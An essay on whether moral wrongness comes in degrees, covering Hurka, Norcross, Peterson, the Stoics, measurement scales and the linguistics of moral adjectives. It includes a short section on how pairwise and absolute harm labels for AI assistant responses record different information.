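# Forbidden or just worse: categories and degrees in human moral judgment, and what safety labels record of them

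## What is the difference between being forbidden and being bad?

People make at least two kinds of moral judgment. They sort acts into categories, as when they say that stealing is wrong or that a guest is free to leave early, and they compare acts, as when they say that one wrong is worse than another. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about how the two are related, and linguists and psychologists have studied how people actually talk and judge. Companies that train AI assistants also ask people to judge the assistants' answers for harm, sometimes by sorting them and sometimes by comparing them.

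The philosopher Thomas Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, starts from the everyday view that murder is more seriously wrong than stealing a car, which is more seriously wrong than breaking a promise to have lunch. Labeling all three acts "wrong" would be accurate but would leave out these differences in seriousness, which nearly everyone recognizes. The differences matter because, as Hurka points out, people should feel more guilt over a more serious wrong and, other things equal, deserve more blame for it.

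Yet in one sense, "wrong" does not come in degrees. If a wrong act is one that morality does not permit, then an act is either wrong or not, and Hurka concedes that no act can be more wrong than another in this sense. Acts can still differ in how seriously wrong they are, which he traces, roughly, to the strength of the duty they break. Similarly, nights at minus five and minus thirty are both below freezing, but the second is much further below.

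### Permissibility and badness

An act is either permissible or not. The categories of permissibility are forbidden, permitted and required, and any one of them can be used to define the others. For example, an act is forbidden if one is required not to do it, and permitted if it is not forbidden. In deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, O(p) means "it is obligatory that p", O(not-p) means "it is forbidden that p", and not-O(not-p) means "it is permitted that p".

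The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the traditional scheme built on these definitions. Everything is obligatory, optional or impermissible, and nothing is more than one of these. "Permissible" covers both the obligatory and the optional, so an act can be both permitted and required. If you have borrowed a friend's car and owe it back by noon, returning it by noon is obligatory, keeping it past noon is impermissible, and also buying the friend dinner is optional.

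Given the definitions, the threefold division is logically equivalent to the rule that nobody is ever required both to do a thing and not to do it. Someone who has promised the same lunch hour to two friends seems obliged to meet both. If both duties stand, he must go to each lunch and also stay away from it, which the division rules out. Its defenders have to say that one of the two duties no longer binds him.

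Bad is a different kind of concept from forbidden. In *Ethics in the Gray Area*, Peterson separates deontic concepts, which we use to tell people what to do, from evaluative concepts such as good and bad, which we use to assess the worth of things. Almost everybody agrees that evaluative concepts come in degrees. A single thing can also be good in one respect and bad in another, as in Peterson's example of Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, which has great music and a weak libretto. The badness of an act is therefore its place on a scale of worth, whether or not the act is forbidden.

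An act can be worse than another and still be allowed. Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, discusses a doctor who hears of an epidemic in a remote village and could go there to help, at great risk to himself. Most people would say that going is better, but that he may stay at home. So "optional" does not mean "indifferent", though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that writers have regularly confused the two. Degree of wrongness is a narrower notion than badness because it ranks only forbidden acts, such as Hurka's three.

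### Four ways to fit them together

Permissibility and badness could be related in at least four ways. In the diagrams below, the worst acts are on the left and a vertical bar marks a boundary.

The simplest picture has categories only:

> forbidden: murder, car theft, broken promise | permitted: kept promise

If moral judgment has only categories, the wrongs within a category are not ranked. Someone who holds this view can say that murder does more damage than a broken promise, but not that it is a graver wrong. Hurka reports, from the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius, that some Stoics held a view like this and took all moral mistakes to be equal. Few people would now go so far, but the categories have a real basis. Norcross, who rejects them, grants that many of the features for which people condemn an act, such as its being a lie or the killing of an innocent person, do not naturally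 come in degrees.

Hurka's own remarks suggest a scale with one line across it:

> murder · · · · · · car theft · · broken promise | kept promise · · · going far beyond duty

On this view, acts fall on a continuous scale, and "forbidden" means everything past a certain point on it. It is hard to say why that point deserves special treatment. Norcross gives the example of Jones, who ought to give 10 percent of his income to charity. Moving from 9 to 10 percent takes him from wrong to right, while moving from 11 to 12 percent only improves an act that was already right, so the step from 9 to 10 has to matter more. As a utilitarian, Norcross judges acts by how much wellbeing they produce, and he answers that both steps give the same extra money to people who need it. Any other cut-off would seem to him just as arbitrary.

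The argument has much less force for someone who thinks that lying or killing is wrong in itself. They can point to a difference in kind at the boundary, since keeping a promise differs from breaking one however similar the two acts are in other respects. Norcross acknowledges this, and he aims his argument at readers who already judge acts by their results.

Those readers may prefer a scale with no line:

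> murder · · · · · · car theft · · broken promise · kept promise · · · going far beyond duty

This is scalar consequentialism, the view that acts are only better or worse, depending on their consequences. It ranks the doctor's going to the village above his staying at home, and can measure the difference, but it doesn't imply that he must go or that he may stay. Brian McElwee objects that on such a view nothing is morally wrong, which he thinks departs from what people believe at least as much as the demanding theories Norcross wants to escape. In *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, Sinhababu (2018) quotes this objection and, in response, looks for a version of the view that keeps the words "right" and "wrong".

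Peterson's gradualism puts a middle zone between the two old categories:

> entirely wrong: murder | partly right and partly wrong: a promise broken to help someone else | entirely right: a promise kept at no cost to anyone

The placing of the examples is only illustrative, but it shows the kind of case that attracts people to the view, an act with serious reasons both for and against it. Peterson argues against the binary view, on which any act that has a moral status is either right or wrong and never a bit of both. He recognizes that a defender of the binary view can accept that murder is more wrong than speeding, since both acts are still wrong. Evidence that people rank wrongs is therefore not evidence for a middle zone between right and wrong.

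A middle zone between right and wrong also differs from a blurred line between them. In a case Peterson borrows from Tom Dougherty, making noise at a party is clearly not wrong at 8 pm and clearly wrong at 3 am, but midnight is hard to call. That may be only because nobody can say which side of the line midnight falls on. A gradualist can hold that acts in the middle zone are partly right and partly wrong even if the zone has sharp edges.

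### Order, distance and a fixed point

To tell which picture fits someone's judgments, we have to look at how much information those judgments contain. Three kinds matter. *Order* is which of two acts is worse, *distance* is how much worse it is, and a *fixed point* is where acts stop being acceptable.

Temperature shows how ranking things, measuring them and marking a limit can differ. A thermoscope, the ancestor of the thermometer, shows only that one thing is warmer than another, while a thermometer shows by how much. According to *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011), Joseph Black's work around 1760 made it possible to tell the two instruments apart. A frost alarm marks a fixed point. It rings whenever the air drops below freezing, and it rings the same way at minus one as at minus forty.

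S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave a general account of such differences by classifying scales according to how their numbers can be changed without losing what they represent. If the numbers represent only order, any change that preserves the order is allowed. If equal gaps between numbers also represent equal differences, one can multiply the numbers by a positive constant and add any constant, x′ = ax + b, as in converting Centigrade to Fahrenheit. Adding a constant moves the zero, so if the zero represents something real, one can only multiply by a positive constant.

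Invented scores for Hurka's three wrongs and a kept promise illustrate this. Lower scores are worse, and zero separates forbidden acts from permitted ones.

| | Murder | Car theft | Broken promise | Kept promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores with the line at zero | −100 | −20 | −2 | 1 |
| Ranks only | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Scores with 50 added | −50 | 30 | 48 | 51 |
| Scores doubled | −200 | −40 | −4 | 2 |

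The ranks preserve the order, but they put murder as close to car theft as a broken promise is to a kept one. Adding 50 to every score preserves the gaps, so murder is still 80 points below car theft, but anyone who still treats zero as the line between acceptable and unacceptable will conclude that stealing a car is acceptable. Doubling every score preserves the order, the relative distances and the line.

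Hurka thinks moral judgments contain distances, at least roughly. He finds it natural to say that the duty not to murder is more than ten times as strong as the duty not to break a promise. Sinhababu argues from a case in which Betsy has promised to see a film with a friend but stays home to play video games. She could also have gone to the film and blown up the theater. Both acts are wrong, but the gap between them is far larger than the gap between playing video games and keeping the promise. Similarly, he adds, a hot summer day and a cold winter night are closer in temperature to each other than either is to the center of the sun. Such comparisons are hard to make sense of if moral judgment only sorts acts into categories, or even if it only ranks them, but they are little help in deciding whether there is a line between permitted and forbidden acts.

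The line between being forbidden and being bad, if there is one, could be like a fixed point in temperature or like the number people assign to that point. An NYU summary of the history of thermometry defines a fixed point as something known to happen always at the same temperature, so that it can serve as a benchmark. Otto von Guericke used the first night frost, and Robert Hooke, in 1663, used the freezing of distilled water. Hooke's was the better choice because distilled water freezes at a definite temperature, while the first frost of a year may be mild or hard. The number assigned to a fixed point, however, is chosen by people. Stevens calls the zero of an interval scale a matter of convention or convenience, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* likewise attributes the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit to human consensus.

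Sinhababu compares the moral line to the cut-off for a "hot" day. A day can truly be hot even though its being hot is only a matter of temperature, and how warm it has to be depends on what the speaker is comparing it with. On his account "right" works the same way, so a scale of better and worse is enough to make some acts right. He prefers this comparison to the freezing point of water, where something changes and people who draw the line elsewhere are mistaken, and to the zero on a thermometer, which a community could move by agreement.

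Even if a scale of good and bad has a natural zero, that zero need not be the line between permitted and forbidden. Norcross allows that a world is good if the total value of the lives in it is above zero and bad if it is below. He then imagines two gods who are each choosing between two worlds. Bart's worlds score +1 and −1, and Lisa's score +1 and +1 billion. Only Bart is choosing between a good world and a bad one, but it still seems far more important to influence Lisa's choice.

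### Two ways to label an answer

People who train AI assistants rely on human raters to tell them which answers are harmful. A *pairwise label* is a rater's choice of the less harmful (or, in some versions, the more harmful) of two responses to the same prompt. For example, a user might ask how to stop a neighbor's dog from barking all night. One response suggests leaving out poisoned meat, and the other suggests cutting a hole in the neighbor's fence so that the dog runs off. The rater picks the fence as less harmful, and the label records only that choice.

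An *absolute label* is a rater's judgment of a single response on its own, usually "safe" or "unsafe". A rater who saw the same two responses one at a time would very likely mark both unsafe. The poison and the hole in the fence would then get the same label, much as murder and the broken lunch promise are both called "wrong".

Judging how harmful an answer is differs slightly from judging how wrong an act is, because the user may never follow the advice. Still, the rater probably has a fuller view of the two responses than either label format can record. That view may be a scale with a line across it, a set of boxes, or a scale with a gray zone, and the two kinds of label seem to keep different parts of it. A single pairwise label records how two responses rank against each other, but not where either falls relative to a fixed point. A single absolute label records which side of a fixed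 point a response falls on, but not how it ranks against others on the same side. This may not hold for labels in bulk, because statistical models can estimate distances from large numbers of comparisons. It does hold for the single comparison in the dog example. If the two responses had suggested earplugs and a polite note to the neighbor, the rater would still have had to choose one, and the pairwise label would have looked exactly the same.

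## Do philosophers think wrongness comes in degrees?

The Stoics, an ancient school, most plainly denied that wrongness comes in degrees, holding that all moral mistakes are equal. The Roman statesman Cicero, who was not a Stoic, set out their reasoning in *Paradoxa Stoicorum*, a short book on six of their theses. *Stoic Paradoxes*, by the Stand-Up Philosophers, quotes his example of a pilot who capsizes a ship. The loss is greater if the cargo is gold than if it is straw, but the pilot's ignorance is the same. On the Stoic view, doing wrong is likewise overstepping a mark, and a person has either overstepped it or not. In a speech that Berno (2017) quotes, Cicero mocked the thesis by having the Stoics hold that someone who needlessly kills a cockerel does no less wrong than someone who strangles his father.

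The Stoic image of the drowning man comes from another of Cicero's works, where it concerns progress toward virtue rather than particular acts. In the passage, translated in *Drowning and a Puppy's First Sight* (Sententiae Antiquae, 2019), a person just below the surface can breathe no better than one on the bottom, and a puppy about to open its eyes sees no more than a newborn. Likewise, someone who has made some progress toward virtue is no less miserable than someone who has made none. The Stoic speaker in Cicero's *De Finibus* (Loeb edition, 1931) gives as the reason that goodness is a matter of kind, not amount. We recognize honey as sweet from its own flavor, without comparing it to other foods, and he thinks we recognize the good in the same way. He concludes that neither virtue nor vice can increase in degree.

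The Stoic image of drowning men fits permission well. A man an inch under water cannot breathe at all, and if "wrong" means "not permitted", a broken lunch promise is no closer to being permitted than a murder is. But it doesn't follow that the two are equally bad. In the fourth book of *De Finibus*, Cicero points out that if several lyres are out of tune, this is equally true of each, but they need not be out of tune by the same amount. He grants that drowning men near the surface cannot breathe yet, but replies that they are nearer to breathing. He argues that if nearness counted for nothing, Plato, who had not reached wisdom by Stoic standards, would have been as blind as the tyrant Phalaris.

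Plutarch, in *De communibus notitiis adversus Stoicos*, looks instead at how Stoics behaved. They called everyone who was not wise equally wicked, yet they refused to speak to some of these people and trusted others with money, chose them for public office and married their daughters to them. Plutarch compares this to treating some swimmers as closer to the harbor than others. A Stoic could answer that he was picking the less dangerous man, not the less wicked one. But it is hard to see why one man would be safer with money than another if their vices were equally grave.

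### A test that acts pass or fail

The binary view agrees with the Stoics that an act is either wrong or not, but it does not have to make all wrongs equal. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century, held that we have several *prima facie* duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, which bind us unless a stronger duty outweighs them. Because the duties differ in strength, weighing them is a matter of degree, but the verdict is not. As Peterson explains, an act is right for Ross if it is the fitting thing to do in light of all the duties that apply, and otherwise it is wrong.

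Standard consequentialism has the same structure with a different test. An act is right if no alternative has better consequences, and wrong otherwise. As Norcross puts it, "a moral miss is as good as a mile". In *Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better*, Gustafsson (2016) imagines a choice among three acts whose consequences are worth 100, 99 and 0. By the standard test, the first is right and the other two are simply wrong.

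One argument for the binary view is that a person deciding whether to break a promise must either break it or keep it, and wants to know whether she may. Uncertain or mixed values don't undermine the binary view. Peterson, who rejects it, concedes that its defenders can count an act as right whenever it is not clearly worse than some alternative. If two careers are so different that neither is better than the other, both choices are then entirely right. Defenders can also accept dilemmas in which every option is wrong, and treat some choices, such as which hand to open a door with, as outside morality.

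Norcross objects that the step across the line between right and wrong does no more good than any other step of the same size. Suppose that Smith and Jones both have to give $10,000 to charity. Smith is wavering between that and $9,000, and Jones between $9,000 and $7,999. If the line has any real importance, it should be more urgent to persuade Smith to give the larger amount, but persuading Jones would bring in one dollar more. Norcross also answers the reply that the best act is special, as first place in a race is. He points out that we also give medals to the top three and could honor all three equally, so the importance of first place looks like a convention.

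The objection assumes that a line between right and wrong must have moral weight of its own. A defender could reject that assumption, using the line to determine which acts are wrong and something else to determine how much each wrong matters.

### One line and different depths

Hurka's account works this way, and he considers two views of what makes a wrong act serious. On the *absolute strength* view, seriousness depends only on the strength of the duty that the act violates. On the *gap* view, it depends on how much stronger that duty is than any duty the act fulfills. Suppose one act violates a duty of strength 10 and fulfills one of strength 6, while another violates a duty of strength 6 and fulfills one of strength 1. The first act is the more serious wrong on the absolute strength view, since 10 is more than 6, but the second is more serious on the gap view, since its gap is 5 and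 the first act's is 4.

The gap view does better when the wrong is a failure to help. Suppose someone who could save ten people from drowning saves six and goes home to watch television. On the absolute-strength view, his wrong is as serious as if he had saved nobody, which ignores the six he saved. Hurka measures the gap by subtraction, not as a proportion, because otherwise giving a child one candy instead of two would be worse than saving six lives instead of ten.

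The gap view does worse when the wrong is something done to a person. Suppose a doctor kills a homeless man and uses his organs to save five patients. The five lives would greatly reduce the gap, but Hurka doesn't think the doctor should feel much less guilt or deserve much less punishment than another killer. He also mentions Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus's play kills his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail to Troy. If his duties as father and as commander are equally strong, there is hardly any gap, yet the killing seems horribly wrong. Hurka puts little weight on this case because some philosophers deny that such conflicts are possible.

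Absolute strength alone cannot measure how serious a wrong killing is either. Suppose killing one innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least twenty others. By absolute strength, a doctor who kills one to save nineteen does as serious a wrong as one who kills and saves nobody. Hurka therefore proposes a mixed view for wrongs of this kind, on which both measures count. The table extends his example, giving the two measures equal weight. Each number is how many lives one would have to wrongly fail to save to do an equally serious wrong.

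| Lives saved by killing one person | Absolute strength | Gap | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 19 | 20 | 1 | 10.5 |
| 20 | permitted | permitted | permitted |

On the gap view, seriousness shrinks steadily to almost nothing as the killing gets closer to being permitted. On the mixed view, each extra life saved lowers seriousness by half a point until the twentieth, which removes the remaining 10.5 at once. Crossing the line between wrong and permitted therefore matters in itself for killing, lying and promise-breaking. For failures to help, Hurka uses the gap alone, so he can agree with Norcross that the last step up to the required donation matters no more than the step before it. Derek Parfit thought that killing one person to save one life fewer than would justify it would be only "slightly wrong". Hurka disagrees, and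 I suspect that most people would side with him if they pictured the victim.

Hurka uses guilt, blame and punishment to test judgments of how serious a wrong is, but these responses can also depend on motive. A killer who acts from sadism may deserve more punishment than one who acts from anger, even if the two killings are equally wrong as acts. Someone may feel shame at his motive as well as guilt at his act. We have to set such differences aside before drawing conclusions about the wrong itself.

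The seriousness of a wrong also matters for choices under uncertainty. In an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor can give a patient one of three treatments. Two look alike, and the doctor knows that one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but each is equally likely to be the cure. The third, safe treatment will cure him almost entirely. Relative to the facts, the safe treatment is certain to be wrong, because one of the others is better. A doctor who only wanted to minimize the chance of acting wrongly would therefore gamble on one of the other two. If giving the safe treatment is a wrong of size 1 and killing the patient is a wrong of size 100, the expected wrong is 1 for the safe treatment and 50 for the gamble, so a doctor who minimizes expected wrongness will choose the safe one. Gustafsson adds that the answer changes if the safe treatment is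 nearly as wrong as killing the patient. If it were a wrong of size 90, the gamble would be better, so knowing only how the three outcomes rank in wrongness would not be enough to decide.

Some philosophers extend this to uncertainty about morality itself. Suppose someone is 60 percent confident in a theory on which act B is slightly wrong, and 40 percent confident in a rival theory on which act A is monstrous. Andrew Sepielli argues that she should do B, even though B is more likely to be the wrong act. His argument requires a common scale for wrongs under both theories, and Hurka admits that such a scale raises further difficulties.

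*More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* is most open to challenge where Hurka relies on duties like Ross's, which vary in strength. Under Kant's test, some acts are wrong because a world where everyone acted on the same principle would be self-contradictory. Self-contradiction has no degrees, so a false promise to have lunch seems to come out as seriously wrong as murder. Hurka counts this against Kant's test. A Kantian could reply that Hurka is begging the question, but would then have to defend something close to the Stoic position that all wrongs are equally serious.

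### Doing without the line

Norcross rejects the line between right and wrong, at least as part of fundamental morality. Critics object that morality is supposed to guide action, and that a theory without "ought" cannot. Norcross replies that reasons can guide us without being commands. If cauliflower is better for me than pizza, I have a reason to eat cauliflower, and the bigger the difference, the stronger the reason. Moral reasons can work the same way. He adds that people may do well to keep using "right" and "wrong" in everyday decisions, and even in systems of punishment. He considers it an empirical question whether a society is happier with these words.

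Norcross argues that a utilitarian cannot use blame to draw the line between right and wrong by calling an act wrong if it is appropriate to punish the person who did it. For a utilitarian, the case for any punishment depends on how much good the punishment does. Norcross imagines Agnes, who has always done as much good as she could. If making her a scapegoat would do slightly more good than leaving her alone, then on a utilitarian view punishing her is appropriate, but it would be absurd to conclude that she had done something wrong.

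Norcross's reply about reasons seems to me a good one for the person choosing, but it helps less with everyone else. Suppose the doctor who hears of the distant epidemic stays at home. Norcross accepts that he can tell the villagers that going would have been much better, but not whether the doctor owed it to them.

Kagan (2025), in *Is Norcross Right about Right?*, finds that Norcross's later book, *Morality by Degrees*, uses "scalar consequentialism" inconsistently. In most passages the term seems to mean rejecting all claims about rightness, but in others Norcross recommends that scalar consequentialists adopt a contextualist account of rightness, on which what counts as right varies with context.

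Sinhababu (2018) avoids this by keeping rightness and wrongness from the start. Context sets the cut-off for "right", as it does for a "hot" day, so people can still call acts right or wrong as they ordinarily do. But if Jones gives 9 percent of his income, "Jones acted rightly" and "Jones acted wrongly" could both be true, because one speaker may be comparing him with his neighbors and another with the most generous people she knows. This is a problem for the account, since people who argue about Jones don't usually think they are only using different standards of comparison.

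### How hard it would have been to do better

Gustafsson stays closer to standard consequentialism. The best act is not wrong at all, and he asks how wrong the others are. If V(x) is the value of an act's consequences, the simplest measure is how far it falls short of the best act available:

> W(x) = the largest value of V(y) − V(x) among the available acts y

For the acts worth 100, 99 and 0, this gives degrees of wrongness of 0, 1 and 100.

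Gustafsson thinks the difficulty of doing better matters too. A soldier who tried to save his comrades by throwing himself on a landmine would probably succeed, but it is extremely hard to bring oneself to try. Gustafsson gives each act a degree of easiness in this sense, E, from 0 for impossible to 1 for no difficulty, and multiplies each shortfall by the easiness of the better act. Suppose someone does an act worth 10 when she could have done one worth 100. Her wrong has size 90 × 0.1 = 9 if the better act had an easiness of 0.1, and 90 × 0.9 = 81 if it had an easiness of 0.9.

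An earlier formula, by Björn Eriksson, also divided by the easiness of the act the person actually did. Folke Tersman found a case where this goes badly wrong:

| Act | Value | Easiness | Wrongness with the division | Wrongness without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 101 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Almost the best | 100 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Worthless | 0 | 0.899 | about 11.2 | 10.1 |

With the division, the almost perfect act counts as nearly nine times as wrong as the worthless one, merely because it is hard to do. Eriksson is willing to accept that going to extra trouble to do wrong makes the wrong worse. Gustafsson answers that this intuition has no basis in consequentialism, because under that theory a better result should never make an act more wrong than its alternatives.

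Gustafsson revised the formula again because of a further case. Someone does a worthless act when she could have produced 1,000 units of value with an easiness of 0.5, so her wrong has size 500. Suppose she also had a very easy option, worth 500 units with an easiness of 0.99. Doing the worthless act then seems worse, since she could so easily have done some good. But 500 × 0.99 is only 495, so the largest product is still 500 and the size of her wrong doesn't change. Gustafsson's final version adds up the missed value, counting each unit at the easiness of the easiest act that would have secured it. The first 500 units count at 0.99 and the next 500 at 0.5, which gives 495 + 250 = 745.

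Difficulty may affect only how much we should blame a person, not how wrong the act is. Hurka separates the two and lets blame depend on factors such as duress. Gustafsson's answer to this doubt is that every plausible theory already ignores impossible acts, so taking account of difficulty only refines a feature those theories already have. I'm not sure this is enough, because a difficult act, unlike an impossible one, is still an option, and its difficulty may only make it more forgivable not to do it.

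### Partly right and partly wrong

The philosophers discussed so far who measure wrongness treat it as a distance from something that is simply right. In Peterson's gradualism, by contrast, an act can be somewhat right and somewhat wrong at once. He claims that our moral language includes and should include concepts such as "a bit wrong", and cites survey data for this. He also claims that some acts really fit these concepts.

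His example involves two people and two things that matter morally, total wellbeing and equality.

| Act | Alice's wellbeing | Bob's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 1 |
| B | 50 | 49 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Act A gives the highest total and C is perfectly equal, while B is best in neither respect but close to the best in both. Peterson holds that all three acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong. He suggests that, on a scale from 0 to 1, B might be right to degree 0.99, and A and C each to about 0.5. He hopes such verdicts could also soften public disputes. Using the story of Ana, who became pregnant at seventeen with a homeless boyfriend and had an abortion, he suggests that some abortions may be neither entirely right nor entirely wrong.

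A defender of the binary view would weigh wellbeing against equality, as Ross weighs duties, and conclude that B is right and the other two are wrong, C perhaps much more seriously. Hurka takes Peterson's "more right" to mean the same as his own "less seriously wrong", but Hurka and Peterson still disagree about B. Someone who chooses B has struck the best balance she could, and it is unclear what she should feel guilty about or do differently because of the missing 0.01. Peterson can answer that she gave up something of moral importance, but a defender of the binary view can agree and still hold that she acted rightly.

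Peterson's link between degrees and several moral aspects is also open to question. On his theory, rightness comes in degrees when no act is best in every respect. Suppose only wellbeing matters, and the options are worth 100, 99 and 0. If B in the table is almost entirely right despite missing the best by one point, it is odd for the 99-point option to be entirely wrong here. So degrees don't seem to require several aspects. Having several aspects also doesn't always produce degrees. Someone who breaks a trivial promise to save a life does badly on promise-keeping, but most people would call the act entirely right.

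### Comparing acts from different situations

Ted Lockhart defends degrees of rightness in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*. He proposes that act x is more right than act y in a given situation if x would be right and y wrong were they the only two options. Suppose someone can save ten people, six or none. If the only options were saving six and saving none, saving six would be right and saving none wrong, so saving six is more right than saving none. This definition ranks the options but doesn't measure how far apart they are.

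Peterson reports Campbell Brown's objection that Lockhart's definition cannot compare degrees of rightness across situations. If one person breaks a lunch promise in Leeds and another commits murder in Lima, the definition does not apply, because nobody had both acts as options. Imagining the acts as rival options and asking which would be right does not solve the problem. Suppose one rescuer saves six people when she could have saved ten, and another saves three when there were only three to save. If these acts were rival options, saving six would be right, but in fact the first rescuer acted wrongly and the second did the best she could.

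Brown (2016), in *The rightest theory of degrees of rightness*, offers a formal alternative. According to Hurka, Brown too uses "more right" to compare acts that fall short of being right by different amounts, but his measure also applies to right acts from different situations, where it depends on how much good each act does. Hurka reaches a similar view of these right acts. He thinks a political leader who was right about a war deserves more credit than one who was right about a minor appointment, even if both did exactly what they should have done.

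### Unclear lines

Doubts about where wrongness begins are easy to confuse with degrees of wrongness. In Dougherty's example of the noisy party, it is indeterminate whether noise at midnight is wrong. He points out that a neighbor therefore cannot tell whether it would be wrong to complain. The residents can sometimes settle this themselves, because parties until midnight become acceptable if they all come to accept them and everybody knows it.

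Miriam Schoenfield imagines a series of abortions in which each fetus is a day, or even a second, older than the one before. If the first abortion is permissible and the last is not, no single step seems to make the difference. She argues that the vagueness about where permissibility ends belongs to morality itself, and would remain even if we knew everything and spoke a perfect language.

None of this shows that wrongness comes in degrees. Hurka could hold that the line is sharp and that acts beyond it differ in seriousness, while a Stoic could hold that all wrongs are equal and still be unsure whether a particular act is wrong. A borderline act is also not the same as a slightly wrong one. Suppose it is unclear whether killing one person becomes permissible at nineteen lives saved or at twenty. On Hurka's mixed view, killing one to save nineteen is then either permitted or gravely wrong,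 but not slightly wrong.

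## Do people talk about right and wrong as matters of degree?

Hurka and Peterson both appeal to how people ordinarily talk, which linguists and psychologists can check. Peterson thinks the results matter to ethics because how people use a word is a reliable guide to what it means. In his view, if nearly all competent speakers persistently and sincerely treat "wrong" as a matter of degree, then it is one. A defender of the binary view could reply that "wrong" is a technical term in moral theory, as "heat" is in physics. Peterson answers that the technical concept of heat allows finer distinctions than the everyday one, whereas a binary concept of wrongness would allow coarser distinctions than the everyday concept does.

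English grammar gives mixed evidence on whether right and wrong come in degrees. "More wrong" is good English, and Sinhababu, who thinks that rightness comes in degrees, takes this as a sign that "wrong" is a *gradable* adjective, one that can apply to a greater or lesser extent. He grants that the lack of "wronger" and "righter" might look like evidence against him. But he adds that Croatian has single words for "right", "righter" and "rightest" (*ispravno*, *ispravnije* and *najispravnije*), so English may be misleading its speakers about their own moral concepts. The missing suffix is weak evidence in any case, because English also lacks "beautifuler" even though some things are more beautiful than others.

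The philosopher Julia Driver tried another test. English speakers sometimes double a word, as in "Is it hot hot?", to ask whether something is very hot or only moderately hot. Driver allows that "wrong wrong" might be acceptable, but "right right" sounds odd to her, and she takes this as evidence that "right" has no degrees. Sinhababu replies with a story in which two children fall off opposite sides of a boat into a stormy sea. Leif throws the only life preserver to one child, and Inga jumps in to rescue the other. Leif might call his own act "right, but not right right". This makes sense, but perhaps because Inga's act was braver, not because it was more right. Driver's examples suggest that "wrong" takes degrees more easily than "right". We would expect this if acts can fall short of a standard by different amounts but cannot meet it by different amounts, as a spelling test can have any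 number of mistakes but only one perfect score.

### "Tall", "full" and "unethical"

A common test for gradable adjectives is whether they combine with words like "very" and "a little". Soria-Ruiz (2021), in *Value and Scale*, gives the example of a courtyard, which can be very good, or a little better than the park, but not very hexagonal. "Wrong" passes this test, since "very wrong" and "a little wrong" are ordinary English. "Very forbidden" and "a little permissible" sound strange, so the words for permissibility seem more like "hexagonal".

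Linguists also distinguish two kinds of gradable adjective. A *relative* adjective such as "tall" applies to anything past a cutoff on a scale, and the cutoff depends on context. For an *absolute* adjective, the cutoff is one end of the scale. A glass is full when it holds as much as it can, and a shirt is dirty if it has any dirt on it. If "unethical" works like "dirty", any ethical flaw makes an act unethical, but if it works like "tall", an act can have some flaws without being unethical.

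*The Scale Structure of Moral Adjectives* (Faroldi and Soria Ruiz, 2017) applies the usual tests to words such as "ethical", "virtuous", "cruel" and "despicable". The table gives shortened versions of its examples.

| Test | "Tall" | Absolute adjectives | Moral adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it be more so? | "tall, but she could be taller" is fine | "full, but it could be fuller" is odd | "ethical, but it could have been more ethical" is fine |
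| Can it have some of the quality without the word applying? | "not tall, but he has some height" is fine | "not open, although it's ajar" is odd | "not cruel, but it has some degree of cruelty" is fine |
| Can it have more than something else without the word applying? | "taller, although she isn't tall" is fine | "dirtier, although it isn't dirty" is odd | "more ethical, although it isn't ethical" is fine, but the same sentence with "despicable" is doubtful |
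| Does adding "for a ..." move the standard? | "tall for a five-year-old" does | "straight for a TV antenna" does not, and implies that it isn't straight | "generous for a miser" does not |
| Do "perfectly" or "slightly" fit? | no | "perfectly clean" and "slightly dirty" do | "perfectly ethical" and "slightly unethical" do |

Moral adjectives mostly behave like "tall" in the first three tests and like absolute adjectives in the last two. The exception is "despicable". If someone says that hiding an office mate's keys is more despicable than eating their snacks, listeners will probably take both to be despicable. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz suspect that this is only a suggestion the speaker can take back, not part of the word's meaning. But if "more wrong" works the same way, someone who calls murder more wrong than theft implies that theft is wrong, and the comparison does not blur the line between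 right and wrong.

Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) describe a similar difference between positive and negative judgments in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*. In their account, acts that people consider undesirable normally violate expectations, while morally desirable acts can meet or exceed them. That could be why a negative moral word suggests that someone has crossed a line, although they did not test whether such words come in degrees.

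Faroldi and Soria Ruiz conclude that moral adjectives are relative, and they offer other explanations for the results of the last two tests. They suggest that adding "for a miser" has no effect because whether an act counts as generous or despicable depends on the moral values of the person judging it, not on the acts it is compared with. This fits poorly with Sinhababu's view that the cut-off for "right" shifts with the comparison, as it does for a "hot" day.

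They explain "perfectly" and "slightly" by the fact that moral adjectives are *multidimensional*, meaning that something can have the quality in one respect and lack it in another. "Healthy" is the standard example. A person's blood pressure may be fine when her cholesterol is not, so "perfectly healthy" means healthy in every respect, and "slightly sick" means sick in some respect. Similarly, "slightly unethical" would mean unethical in some respect, and the act need not fall just past the end of a single scale.

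Speakers also talk about how far apart things are in value, but only roughly. Soria-Ruiz points out that "volunteering is better than donating, but not much better" makes sense, which it could not if "better" conveyed only an order. "Twice as good" also makes sense, but "1.38 times as good" doesn't. "1.38 times as hot" sounds odd too, unless someone names a scale such as Celsius, because a ratio requires a fixed zero. He therefore proposes that "good", when people apply it to things rather than states of affairs, has a scale that allows round ratios but not precise ones.

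Faroldi and Soria Ruiz found people writing "twice as cruel", including in a newspaper and a song, but they doubt that such phrases are exact. They also argue that cruelty does not simply add up. Making someone run in the heat is cruel, and so is making him run in the rain, but running in the rain on a hot day might be pleasant. So people do talk the way Hurka does when he says the duty not to murder is more than ten times as strong as the duty not to break a promise, but ordinary usage gives no reason to treat the ten as a measurement.

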